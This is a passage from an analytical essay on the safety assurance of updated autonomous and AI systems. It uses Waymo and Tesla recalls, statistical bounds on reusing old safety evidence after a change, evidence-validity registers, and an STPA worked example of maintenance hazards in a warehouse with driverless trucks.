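The Tesla recall and Waymo's school-bus recall both followed a specific update. A second Waymo recall, in 2026, shows that not every software recall is evidence of a maintenance hazard.

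*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that in Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

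| | Tesla, 2021 | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 11,704 | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Software covered | One firmware version | Releases from 20 August 2025 until the fix of 5 November | Driving system with production dates from March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Change identified as the trigger | Communication between two chips | Prediction of other road users' intentions | None |

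The defect looks much like the one in the school-bus case. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. But a system can prioritise two sensible rules badly from the beginning, and the production dates in this recall cover more than four years. The remedy was partly operational, with better identification of planned closures and more help from remote assistants, and neither measure suggests a faulty update.

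A software recall shows that the manufacturer found a safety defect and corrected it with new software, but not that the older software was safe. The filing also does not rule out that an update contributed. The thirteen known events in less than six weeks might reflect a recent change, or just more roadworks on the cars' routes. Waymo could investigate by running the recorded sensor data from Phoenix and San Francisco through earlier releases. If those releases also steered into the construction zones, the defect predated the latest update.

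## What past safety evidence proves after a change

Before the release of August 2025, Waymo's features for priority vehicles had not made its cars drive past stopped school buses. This was good evidence about the old software, but it did not show how the same features would behave with new predictions. Developers who update a system often rely on its past record all the same, using an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

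- The old version has a good safety record.
- The new version is no worse than the old one.
- The new version therefore inherits the old one's record.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose latest language model matches or beats two earlier versions on safety benchmarks. Both earlier versions have been used safely for over a year, so the developer infers that the latest one is safe too. Regulators of medical devices and railways accept related arguments, subject to legal tests of equivalence.

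Applying old safety evidence to a changed system is attractive because new evidence is expensive. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that assessors tend to reuse all of the old evidence, which can make them overconfident, or none of it, which wastes information.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet of cars drives T miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT reaches 3. A fleet with a true rate above 3/T would therefore have had at least a 95% chance of a fatal crash in those T miles. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't show that.

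The rule of three also works for tests. It estimates that 30, 300 and 3,000 failure-free trials are needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29, 299 and 2,995.

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a very long test distance to show that a car has a low fatality rate. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses as a benchmark. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to establish with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

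A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new software version every six weeks would drive 12 million miles on each version. Even if nobody dies, that distance is only enough to support an upper bound of one fatal crash per 4 million miles.

After five years, the fleet has driven 520 million miles. If there were no fatalities, the company could pool those miles and claim a bound of one fatality per 173 million miles, better than the human rate of one per 92 million. But pooling assumes that every version was equally safe, which is what the inheritance argument is meant to establish. Without that assumption, the bound for the current version is still one per 4 million miles, however long the fleet has run. To get a bound that matches the human rate for a single version, the company would have to run that version unchanged for more than two and a half years.

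*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that a reliability claim about a software version rest on tests of that version, and it expects some road testing of every version.

Six weeks of driving is much more informative about common events. If the fleet has a minor collision every 500,000 miles, a typical version has about 24 in that time. A release that doubled the rate would have about 48, and the company would probably notice. It would be much less likely to notice an increase in rare, severe accidents, which matter most.

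The rule of three also treats each mile as an independent trial. But failures cluster, because a car that meets a sudden change in driving conditions may make several mistakes in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though it does not always do so. If a version's six weeks fall in a dry summer, its failure-free record is also poor evidence of how safely it will drive in snow.

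Poor records weaken the first premise further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a safety monitor that decides when to override a car's planned movement. Some logs show that the monitor failed but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a real danger. An assessor who relies on such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. The paper describes a better log, which stores the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions with every decision. With such logs, a company could at least work out which version produced which part of its record.

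### Reasons to doubt that the new version is no worse

The second premise often rests on a better average score, which can hide serious drops in performance in particular conditions. The hypothetical pedestrian detector that improved overall but failed on wet roads at dusk would have passed a comparison of average scores.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses how confident an assessor can be, for ordinary software, that a changed system is at least as reliable as the old one. Programmers who fix a bug are more likely to improve a program than to harm it, but on that basis alone the paper suggests a cautious figure of only 50% confidence. A replacement part can meet its own specification more reliably and still make the system less reliable, if the specification misstates what the system needs. Adding an independent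 safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies much more confidence, though the check may bring a design fault of its own.

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this confidence in practice. It should usually be lower for a retrained model than for a bug fix of similar size, because engineers can't trace which behaviour the retraining affects.

### What a little doubt does to the conclusion

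Littlewood and colleagues also calculated what follows if the assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Their example is a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. The measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed.

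Suppose the old system's probability of failure is p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the new system is exactly as good as the old one with probability c, and fails every time with probability 1 − c. The expected probability of failure, averaged over the two possibilities, is then

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

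If p is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the result is 0.1009. An assessor who is 90% sure that the replacement is no worse than a system that fails once in 1,000 demands therefore can't rule out an expected failure rate of about one in ten. The 10% doubt accounts for 0.1 of the 0.1009.

The old system's reliability is also uncertain. Suppose the assessor is only 99% sure that it fails on no more than 0.001 of demands. In the worst case, this 1% doubt does not overlap with the 10% doubt about the replacement, so both beliefs hold with a probability of only 89%. The result rises to 0.11089.

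Testing the new system helps quickly, as the paper's figures show.

| Evidence, with p = 0.001 and c = 0.9 | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Old system's reliability known exactly, no tests of the new one | 0.1009 |
| 1% doubt about the old system, no tests | 0.11089 |
| Same doubt, 10 failure-free tests | 0.00513 |
| Same doubt, 1,000 failure-free tests | 0.00104 |

A single success rules out a system that always fails. After ten successes, the worst case is a system that fails on nearly 10% of demands. Such a system handles ten demands in a row without failing about 37% of the time, so the probability of having such a system falls from 11% to about 4%.

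The worst-case figure never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The new system could be exactly as good as the old one and still be "no worse", and the old one could fail at a rate of exactly 0.001 and still meet "no more than 0.001". Test results can only shift belief among the possibilities that the assessor has allowed for, and in the worst case none of these is a failure rate below 0.001.

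An assessor can get below this floor by justifying some confidence that the old system was much better than 0.001. With 50% confidence that it had no faults, 1,000 failure-free tests bring the figure down to 0.00036. That confidence may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but it is hard to defend for a pedestrian detector, which is known to make mistakes.

### The same calculation for a driverless car

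Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an updated car. They assume that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers. Given that prior confidence, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to show with 95% confidence that the old version is at least as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many more miles the new version then needs to support the same claim. The last column uses the invented fleet.

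| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 10 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 85 weeks |

The inheritance argument is valid in the first row, where the old version's miles count in full. Even a 1% doubt requires more driving than a six-week release schedule allows.

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version's design and has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably as good. A longer clean record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. In the worst case, the likeliest explanation for such a long record is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

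Evidence from before a change can still replace some of the testing needed after it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They leave software updates to future work, so the amount of testing replaced may be different for a retrained model.

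### Why the old record is not a cautious starting point

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as test results arrive. An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this can be optimistic, even though it seems cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

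For example, suppose the old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.01 or 0.0001. If the assessor uses the same prior for the new system, 1,000 failure-free tests practically rule out the higher rate, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.0001.

But perhaps the developers improved the system only in the bad case, cutting a rate of 0.01 to 0.001. The new system is then certainly no worse than the old one, and its expected rate before testing is much lower. The 1,000 tests would have exposed the original flaw, but a system with a rate of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing them all. After a clean result, the expected rate is about 0.00036, more than three times the supposedly cautious estimate.

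No prior is conservative for every purpose. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to work out the worst case again.

### Whether this is too cautious for small changes

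An expected failure rate of one in ten is absurdly high for a system whose only change was a corrected spelling mistake. If companies had to drive millions of miles after every small change, they would also leave known faults in service longer. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their results may be too conservative to use directly in some safety arguments.

Zhao and colleagues describe a more technical defence of small updates. A car may have a simple safety system, separate from its learned components, that stops the car when something goes wrong. If that system catches most of the learned components' errors, the car's overall accident rate might stay roughly constant while developers retrain those components.

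Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that this defence is weak because retraining changes the errors that the safety system has to catch. Suppose the safety system is good at stopping for stationary objects but poor at reacting to cyclists crossing the road. If the old detector missed parked cars and the new one misses cyclists, the car becomes more dangerous even if the new detector makes fewer mistakes.

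The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short showed. The formula still allows for changes whose effect is small, because the assessor can justify a higher c for them. With p at 0.001, confidence of 99.9% gives a worst case of 0.002, only twice the old rate. But 99.9% is hard to justify from a history of updates alone. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 updates in a row that made nothing worse, which would take almost 350 years at one every six weeks. A direct argument about the change is more practical, for example that it affects only the text on a display and that no other program reads that text.

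The objection is therefore valid against using 0.1009 as a forecast for a routine update. The inheritance argument still fails, because this high figure can be lowered only by testing the new version or giving a specific reason why the change cannot affect safety.

### Recording which evidence depends on which version

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as requiring both that evidence support every claim and that the evidence be valid. After an update, the safety case may look complete because every claim still has a test report, even though some reports describe software no longer in use.

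Several proposals from 2026 try to prevent this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state which model versions it covers and which events, such as a model update, require a reassessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, adds sensor replacement, recalibration, new firmware and new tasks to these events. It recommends analysing each safety-relevant change, then running targeted tests if the change is minor or repeating the evaluation if it affects core behaviour.

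Srivastava sets out the most detailed scheme, an "Evidence Validity Register". Each entry links a piece of evidence to the claim it supports and records the exact configuration tested, the test conditions, an owner and a review date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and classes each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the register gives a default response.

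| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks the evidence | Evidence stands | Evidence stands |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person checks the evidence | Evidence stands |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Repeat the test | A person checks the evidence |

Suppose a car company retrains its pedestrian detector and classes this as a major change. The detector's old results on test images depend critically on the model, so they become invalid, and the claim they supported counts as unresolved until the company has new results. The model is also relevant to track tests of emergency braking, so these need repeating. Until a set deadline, the old track results can support the car's existing authorisation but not an extension to new roads. Measurements of the brakes alone remain valid.

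This is a sensible compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it, but it relies on people correctly judging dependencies and changes in advance. A register would have helped Waymo only if someone had recorded that the evidence about school buses depended on the prediction software. Anthropic's short instruction might well have counted as a patch. Srivastava partly addresses missing dependencies by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if an entry lists none, but this rule does not help if the list is incomplete. Nobody has yet validated the proposed scheme in practice.

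*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) suggests writing a contract for each component to make dependencies easier to see. The contract states the conditions the component needs and what other components may expect from it, including response times and how it reports uncertainty. If an update keeps to the contract, engineers may need to renew only the evidence for that component. If the update changes the contract, several safety claims may no longer hold.

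Small changes can also add up, which Srivastava's scheme does not model. Suppose each of 20 patches lowers a detector's sensitivity by 0.2 percentage points. Testers who compare each version only with the previous one may see no difference each time, even though sensitivity falls by four points in total. Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change. They could also compare each release with a fixed earlier version, not just the previous one.

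Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template supports this claim with a controlled update process, no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks, live safety indicators within preset limits, and a record of who approved the new safety case.

The benchmark condition is too easy to meet with a small test. If the old detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians and the new one misses 10, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though the misses have doubled. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues use a better condition, which requires the developer to show with a stated confidence that any decline is smaller than a fixed margin. A small test makes that condition harder to meet.

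A safety case can also cover updates that do not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. Its main claim covers the system and its updates over three months. A fleet with six-week releases would get about two updates in that time. Nobody can test those versions when writing the safety case, so the evidence has to be about the update process, for example how often earlier releases made something worse and how soon the company noticed.

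All of these methods require the system's owner to know when it has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a language model run by another company, which may update it without notice. The owner may then have a complete safety case for a version that the supplier has already replaced.

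## The case for treating maintenance as a causal layer

A company can learn from good records that an update has undermined part of its safety case, but it needs hazard analysis to work out in advance how an update might cause harm. An analyst who studies a single version of a system may never consider that question.

### What the claim means

A causal layer is a level of a system that analysts search separately for causes of hazards. They often search design, by asking what the builders could get wrong, and operation, by asking what users and surroundings could do. The claim is that they should also search maintenance, by asking how each hazard could be caused by work on the system after it enters service, or by a decision not to do that work.

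One hazard is a driverless car moving too fast and too close to a person to stop. Analysts looking for causes in the car's design might find that the training data contained few pictures taken at night. In operation, they might find a remote assistant who misreads the scene, and in maintenance, a camera that a garage refitted half a degree too low.

Treating maintenance as a causal layer only means looking for causes of accidents there too. Design may still cause more accidents than maintenance, and one accident may have causes in several layers.

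Other safety terms sound similar but mean different things. Suppose engineers retrain a pedestrian detector in March, and the new version fails to detect people on wet roads at dusk. In November, a car using that version encounters someone in those conditions.

- A life-cycle phase is a period of time. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, divide a system's life into development and use, and place maintenance within use. In March, the cars were carrying passengers while the engineers retrained the detector. Operation and maintenance happened in the same phase but involved different people and different mistakes.
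- A triggering event exposes a weakness that already exists. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses "triggering conditions" for inputs that do this, such as the wet road at dusk. Maintenance had created the weakness eight months earlier. Maintenance can also be the trigger, as when Anthropic's engineers deleted a workaround and exposed an older fault.
- A protective barrier stops a hazard from arising or from leading to harm. A radar that can brake without the detector is one example. Maintenance can repair a barrier or disable it, as the technician did by setting the chemical tank's alarm too high.

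### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A system's behaviour in service depends on things that maintenance alters.
2. Some hazards arise only through change.
3. Those hazards can occur without any part failing.
4. An analysis of one fixed version cannot find them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since maintenance alters models, thresholds, sensors and the software around them. The second needs an example in which the old and new versions are both acceptable, such as the tuberculosis reader tested in Ho Chi Minh City. Each version worked about equally well with its own threshold, and the hazard comes from mixing the two. The new version with the old threshold could overload the laboratory, and the old version with a threshold near the new one would miss many people with the disease.

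The number of possible version combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. If a car's detector, threshold, camera and braking program each have an old and a new version, there are 16 combinations, 14 of which mix old and new versions. A garage that replaces the parts one at a time takes the car through three of these mixed combinations, and an interrupted installation or a partial rollback could leave the car in one.

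The tuberculosis example also supports the third premise, because both programs work as designed.

The fourth premise is true only in a narrow sense. An analyst could list all 14 mixed combinations and study each one as a fixed version. But she would think to do this only if she had already considered how people replace parts, which is already a search of maintenance.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an analysis must cover change, not that change needs its own layer. Maintenance warrants a separate layer because it has its own decision-makers, commands and feedback. On the road, software gives commands to brake and steer, and sensors measure the result. In maintenance, engineers release, delay or withdraw versions and learn the results from tests and complaints. An analyst who draws only the braking loop has nowhere to record that an engineer released a model before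 anyone had reset its threshold.

Older industries offer some support. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls intentional changes a common factor in accidents. Before the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, workers had removed a reactor to repair a crack and installed a temporary pipe in its place without a proper hazard analysis. The crack had resulted from an earlier change to the process. In Walkerton, Canada, where contaminated drinking water made people ill, the government had privatised its water-testing laboratory without considering how the environment ministry would then learn of bad results. This changed how results were reported without altering any equipment. A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI component if it ended the contract of the firm that monitors it without considering who would then report problems.

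### What existing methods do about change

STPA already has a final step for change, in which Leveson asks analysts to consider how a system's safety controls could degrade over time and to revisit the analysis whenever someone plans to change the design. Her example is a warning light on a high-voltage cabinet. The analysis should lead to later checks that workers still know what the light means, because they may find ways around it or something may block their view of it. Her general list of causes also includes "incorrect modification" of the rules a controller follows. People who want a maintenance layer are therefore mostly asking analysts to take this final step as seriously as the earlier ones.

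In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) set a precedent for adding a whole level. Their method, HILLS, applies HAZOP's guide words to the whole system, to the model's life cycle and to the inside of the model. In their trial on an underwater robot that has to find its dock, applying "wrong" to the labelling of training pictures gives "wrong label", which can make the robot's detector inaccurate. They call such a problem a latent hazard because it cannot cause an accident directly. They separate the life-cycle level because an analysis of the whole system alone would not identify problems like this. The same reasoning supports a level for maintenance, although they do not add one.

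Burton traces failures back along a causal chain. A cause, such as unsuitable training data, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. When a triggering condition exposes it, the model makes an error, and a failure follows if later software does not compensate. Bad retraining would fit easily into this chain as another cause, but Burton starts from a model that has already finished training. In his sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, he lists no design-time measure against distributional shift, or drift, only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation.

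Researchers have also adapted STPA to learned components. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers and found that most considered only the system in operation. By their table, just two also modelled development. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. An analyst can then treat a developer's poor choice of training objective as an unsafe control action, just like a missed command to brake.

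In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three systems, including a sepsis warning for premature babies and an insulin pump run by a learning algorithm. They turned the results into a guideline called PHASE. They suggest recording changes over time in the control diagram. For example, if further learning changes the pump's doses, the analyst revises the diagram's command from the algorithm to the pump. This keeps the diagram current but does not prompt the analyst to look for harmful changes before they happen.

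*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) mentions updates in two roles. An update can leave a human supervisor with an outdated understanding of the AI she controls, and it can also be a command she gives to correct a misbehaving AI.

| Method | Where change appears | What has no separate place |
|---|---|---|
| STPA, Leveson | Controls that degrade; new analysis for each planned change | Retraining |
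| HILLS, Qi and colleagues | Errors in data, labels, settings and deployment | Retraining, updates and sensor replacement |
| Causal chain, Burton | Distributional shift | Updates in service |
| DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues | A development process that repeats as a spiral | Maintenance |
| PHASE, Rismani and colleagues | Revisions to the control diagram | Maintenance |
| Loss-of-control factors, Barrett and colleagues | Updates as a cause of misunderstanding and as a command | Phases other than operation |

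An analyst could study maintenance with any of these methods, since they all allow for change to some extent. But most of the adaptations to AI cover change less than Leveson's original method does, even though learned components probably require more coverage of it.

### Maintenance as more development

One objection is that maintenance only passes on design errors, so a separate layer counts them twice. Avizienis and colleagues define maintenance as including every modification during use, and conclude that "maintenance is a development process". If they are right, an analyst who has checked development for bad data, wrong objectives and weak tests has already checked retraining. With a separate layer, she would list wrong labels twice, and if she put their probability at 1% and added both entries, she would get 2%. The objection also holds that some hazards that seem to come from maintenance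 are old design errors. In Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, new predictions exposed a poor choice about which rule should take priority.

Retraining can cause accidents in ways that original development cannot, because a retrained model replaces one already in service. The new model may fail on cases the old one handled, inherit a threshold chosen for the old one, or confuse staff who have learned the old one's weaknesses. Its training data may also reflect treatment that the old model prompted. A search of the original development would miss all these causes. Retraining does use the same tools as the original development, and wrong labels should be counted only once in any calculation.

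Much maintenance also takes place far from the developers. A garage that replaces a windscreen, for example, has no part in developing the detector behind it. Avizienis and colleagues place maintainers in the system's use environment rather than its development environment, and note that some may lack competence.

In the Waymo case, either keeping the old predictions or ranking the rules differently would probably have prevented the behaviour, so both the update and the design choice were causal factors. An analyst who recorded only the design error would have no reason to ask for new school-bus tests the next time the predictions changed.

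### Configuration management

One objection is that another layer of analysis would only add paperwork, because industries already have ways to control changes. Configuration management means recording every version of every part and controlling who may change them. "Management of change" procedures require someone to assess a change before it goes ahead. Leveson says that most industries already have such procedures, but infers from the many accidents after unassessed changes that people widely fail to enforce them. This gives the objection some force, because a longer assessment will not help if people skip it.

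But a procedure that requires an assessment does not specify what to look for. A perfect version record for the tuberculosis reader would show that a clinic had installed the new software and kept the old threshold, but not that this combination could overwhelm the laboratory. To see that risk, the assessor would need a hazard analysis that linked the threshold to the model.

These procedures also start only when someone proposes a change, so they aren't triggered by drift, a loosening camera bracket or a supplier's unannounced update. The Space Shuttle programme had this problem. Engineers had recognised during design that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle's heat protection. But according to Leveson, the programme's standard required them to revisit hazards only when a design was new or changed, and had no process for updating the analysis when something odd happened in flight.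 Foam kept coming off, and managers waived the requirement before each flight until the loss of *Columbia*.

An analyst can examine weak enforcement by asking who can approve a release without the required tests, what would tempt them to do so, and who would find out. A search for maintenance hazards should therefore include configuration management among the controls it examines. If a company's configuration management works well and covers drift and suppliers, the search may add little.

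### Weekly releases

Suppose a full hazard analysis takes a team six weeks and the company releases new software every week. When the team finishes, the version it studied is six releases out of date. Analysing a year's 52 releases would take 312 team-weeks. Rismani and colleagues warn that PHASE needs expertise and time, and Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as slower and more complex than ordinary STPA. A team that cannot keep up may start approving releases without reading them, which could be worse than having no analysis.

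The team can analyse the kinds of change and the process that produces them, instead of every release. It works out once what could go wrong when anyone retrains the detector or changes a threshold, and writes down the assumptions that keep each kind of change safe. It then checks each release against those assumptions and repeats the full analysis only if one no longer holds. If the first analysis takes eight weeks, each check takes half a day, and four releases a year need the full six-week analysis, the total is about 37 team-weeks.

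These numbers are invented, and the saving depends on reliable checks. Leveson expects reanalysis not to be "overly burdensome" if engineers have documented the original reasoning, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. A team that cannot tell in half a day which releases matter has a good reason to release less often. A model that learns continually is harder still to check because it has no separate releases, so the team could analyse only the learning process and the limits on it.

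### Updates that remove hazards

Most updates are meant to fix something, so treating maintenance as a source of danger may encourage companies to delay repairs and leave known faults on the road. A recently closed American investigation supports this worry.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints over nine months that cars had braked for no reason at highway speed with driver-assistance features on. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the inquiry, describes a typical case as a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The complaints concerned features such as adaptive cruise control, which NHTSA distinguishes from the automatic emergency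 braking at fault in Tesla's October 2021 recall.

Tesla released firmware updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected braking. NHTSA's investigation eventually covered 695,000 cars. Neither the 1,182 complaints to the agency nor the 25,731 reports from Tesla included a crash. New incidents became rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

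The updates probably helped, since they targeted this behaviour and reports later became rare. But the document gives no yearly counts for 2022 or 2023, so it does not show how soon the decline began. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, including the October 2021 recall and the opening of the investigation, so some of the decline may reflect drivers who lost interest in complaining. The agency adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

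Tesla's move in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone may also have helped cause the problem. NHTSA reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" this move. It was a design change for cars built without radar, but would have been maintenance for cars already on the road whose software stopped using their radar. NHTSA does not separate the two cases in the document, or say that the move caused the braking.

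The objection is correct that updates often make systems safer, but this is a reason to include maintenance in the analysis. If an update would remove a hazard, delaying it leaves the hazard in place, and a withheld or late command already counts as potentially unsafe in STPA. The analysis should therefore cover missing or late updates as well as harmful ones. An analyst who looked only for harmful updates would indeed push the company towards too little maintenance.

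Even if 95 of 100 releases removed a hazard, the company would still need to find the five that introduced one.

### What would count against the claim

The most direct test would be to give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours. One group would use ordinary STPA, including its step on change, and the other would also search maintenance as a causal layer. Experts would then judge which of the listed causes were real, without knowing which group had listed them. If the second group found no more real causes than the first, or found extra ones only by missing others, the layer would not be worth having.

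The closest thing to such a test is a comparison by Qi and colleagues, who judged DeepSTPA more comprehensive than STPA. But they were rating their own method against other researchers' published analysis, and they used only one automatic braking system. They also tested the effect of adding development and the model's inner workings to the analysis, not the effect of adding maintenance.

Past incidents could provide another test. Researchers could describe a system to analysts as it stood just before a harmful update, and see whether those who searched maintenance for hazards were more likely to foresee the problem. The analysts would have to be unaware of the incident, which would rule out most specialists for a case as well known as Waymo's.

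Accident investigations could also undermine the second premise. If they showed that almost every accident after an update involved a hazard evident from the new version alone, a company could rely on a thorough analysis of each new version. A separate layer would matter only for mixed versions, old habits and neglected work, which might be too rare to justify one. The older figures on industrial control systems can't settle this, because they count changes after commissioning but don't show which hazards a fresh analysis would have caught.

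The case is weak for some systems. If a locked model sorts parts in a sealed factory cell for six months, with one camera and constant lighting, maintenance has little opportunity to cause harm. An analyst could reasonably cover maintenance with a single question about what happens if the camera breaks.

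## How to analyse maintenance hazards, with a worked example

STPA treats people as controllers, just as it does software, so an analyst can apply its steps unchanged to a maintenance organisation. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. The example below is invented.

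A warehouse runs 40 driverless trucks that carry pallets along aisles where people also work. Each truck has a top speed of 3 metres per second, a camera and a pedestrian detector, and brakes when the detector reports someone in its path. The site operator runs the warehouse and hires a contractor to replace broken cameras. A data team retrains the detector every quarter on pictures from the trucks, and a release manager decides which version the trucks use.

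### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here the losses are injury to a person and damage to goods or trucks. Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: A truck is moving too fast and too close to a person to stop.
- H2: A truck is standing in an escape route.

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the truck is in an unsafe state" does not specify what to prevent. They also suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

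The analyst reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that a truck must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. The analyst also writes a constraint in case prevention fails. If a truck gets too close to a person to stop in time, the system must detect this and limit the harm. This constraint doesn't specify a method, so engineers can choose a soft bumper, a horn or another measure.

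### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure shows who can give commands to whom, and what information each controller gets back. Analysts usually draw it as a diagram, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The table gives the same information for the warehouse.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Orders camera replacements from the contractor; starts, stops and slows trucks | Contractor's job sheets; trucks' fault messages |
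| Contractor | Replaces and aligns cameras | Live picture from the new camera |
| Release manager | Asks the data team to retrain; releases models to trucks and rolls them back | Data team's test results; list of installed models |
| Data team | Retrains the detector | Pictures from the trucks, once a quarter |
| Truck's braking program | Applies and releases the brakes | Detector's output; wheel speed |

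The analyst then checks whether each controller has the information it needs for its commands. The data team does not, because its pictures arrive without a record of which camera took them, and neither the contractor nor the site operator reports a change of camera.

Gaps like this are common in software companies too. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a diagram, with only four boxes, of a Google system. The team noticed at once that one controller lacked the feedback it needed to make decisions. Holthaus finds that developers usually design commands carefully but spend little or no time on feedback.

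A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. The warehouse analyst could add more later, such as the camera's manufacturer if it can update the camera's own software. An arrow on the diagram means only that someone can give a command. In later steps, the analyst considers what happens if nobody follows it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A controller can create a hazard in four ways: by withholding a command, giving it in the wrong circumstances, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying it for too long or too short.

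The truck's braking program could fail to brake for a person, stop for a shadow while the truck is in an escape route, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analyst asks whether each maintenance command could go wrong in the same four ways.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release model | Trucks keep a faulty model although a corrected one is ready (H1) | Trucks get a model that nobody has tested with their type of camera (H1) | Trucks get a new model before its matching decision threshold (H1, H2) | The release stops before it reaches every truck, so some keep the faulty model (H1) |
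| Replace camera | A truck keeps working with a clouded lens (H1) | A truck gets a camera that shortens its detection range and returns to full speed (H1) | The contractor replaces the camera after the safety check instead of before it (H1) | The contractor leaves before aligning the camera (H1) |
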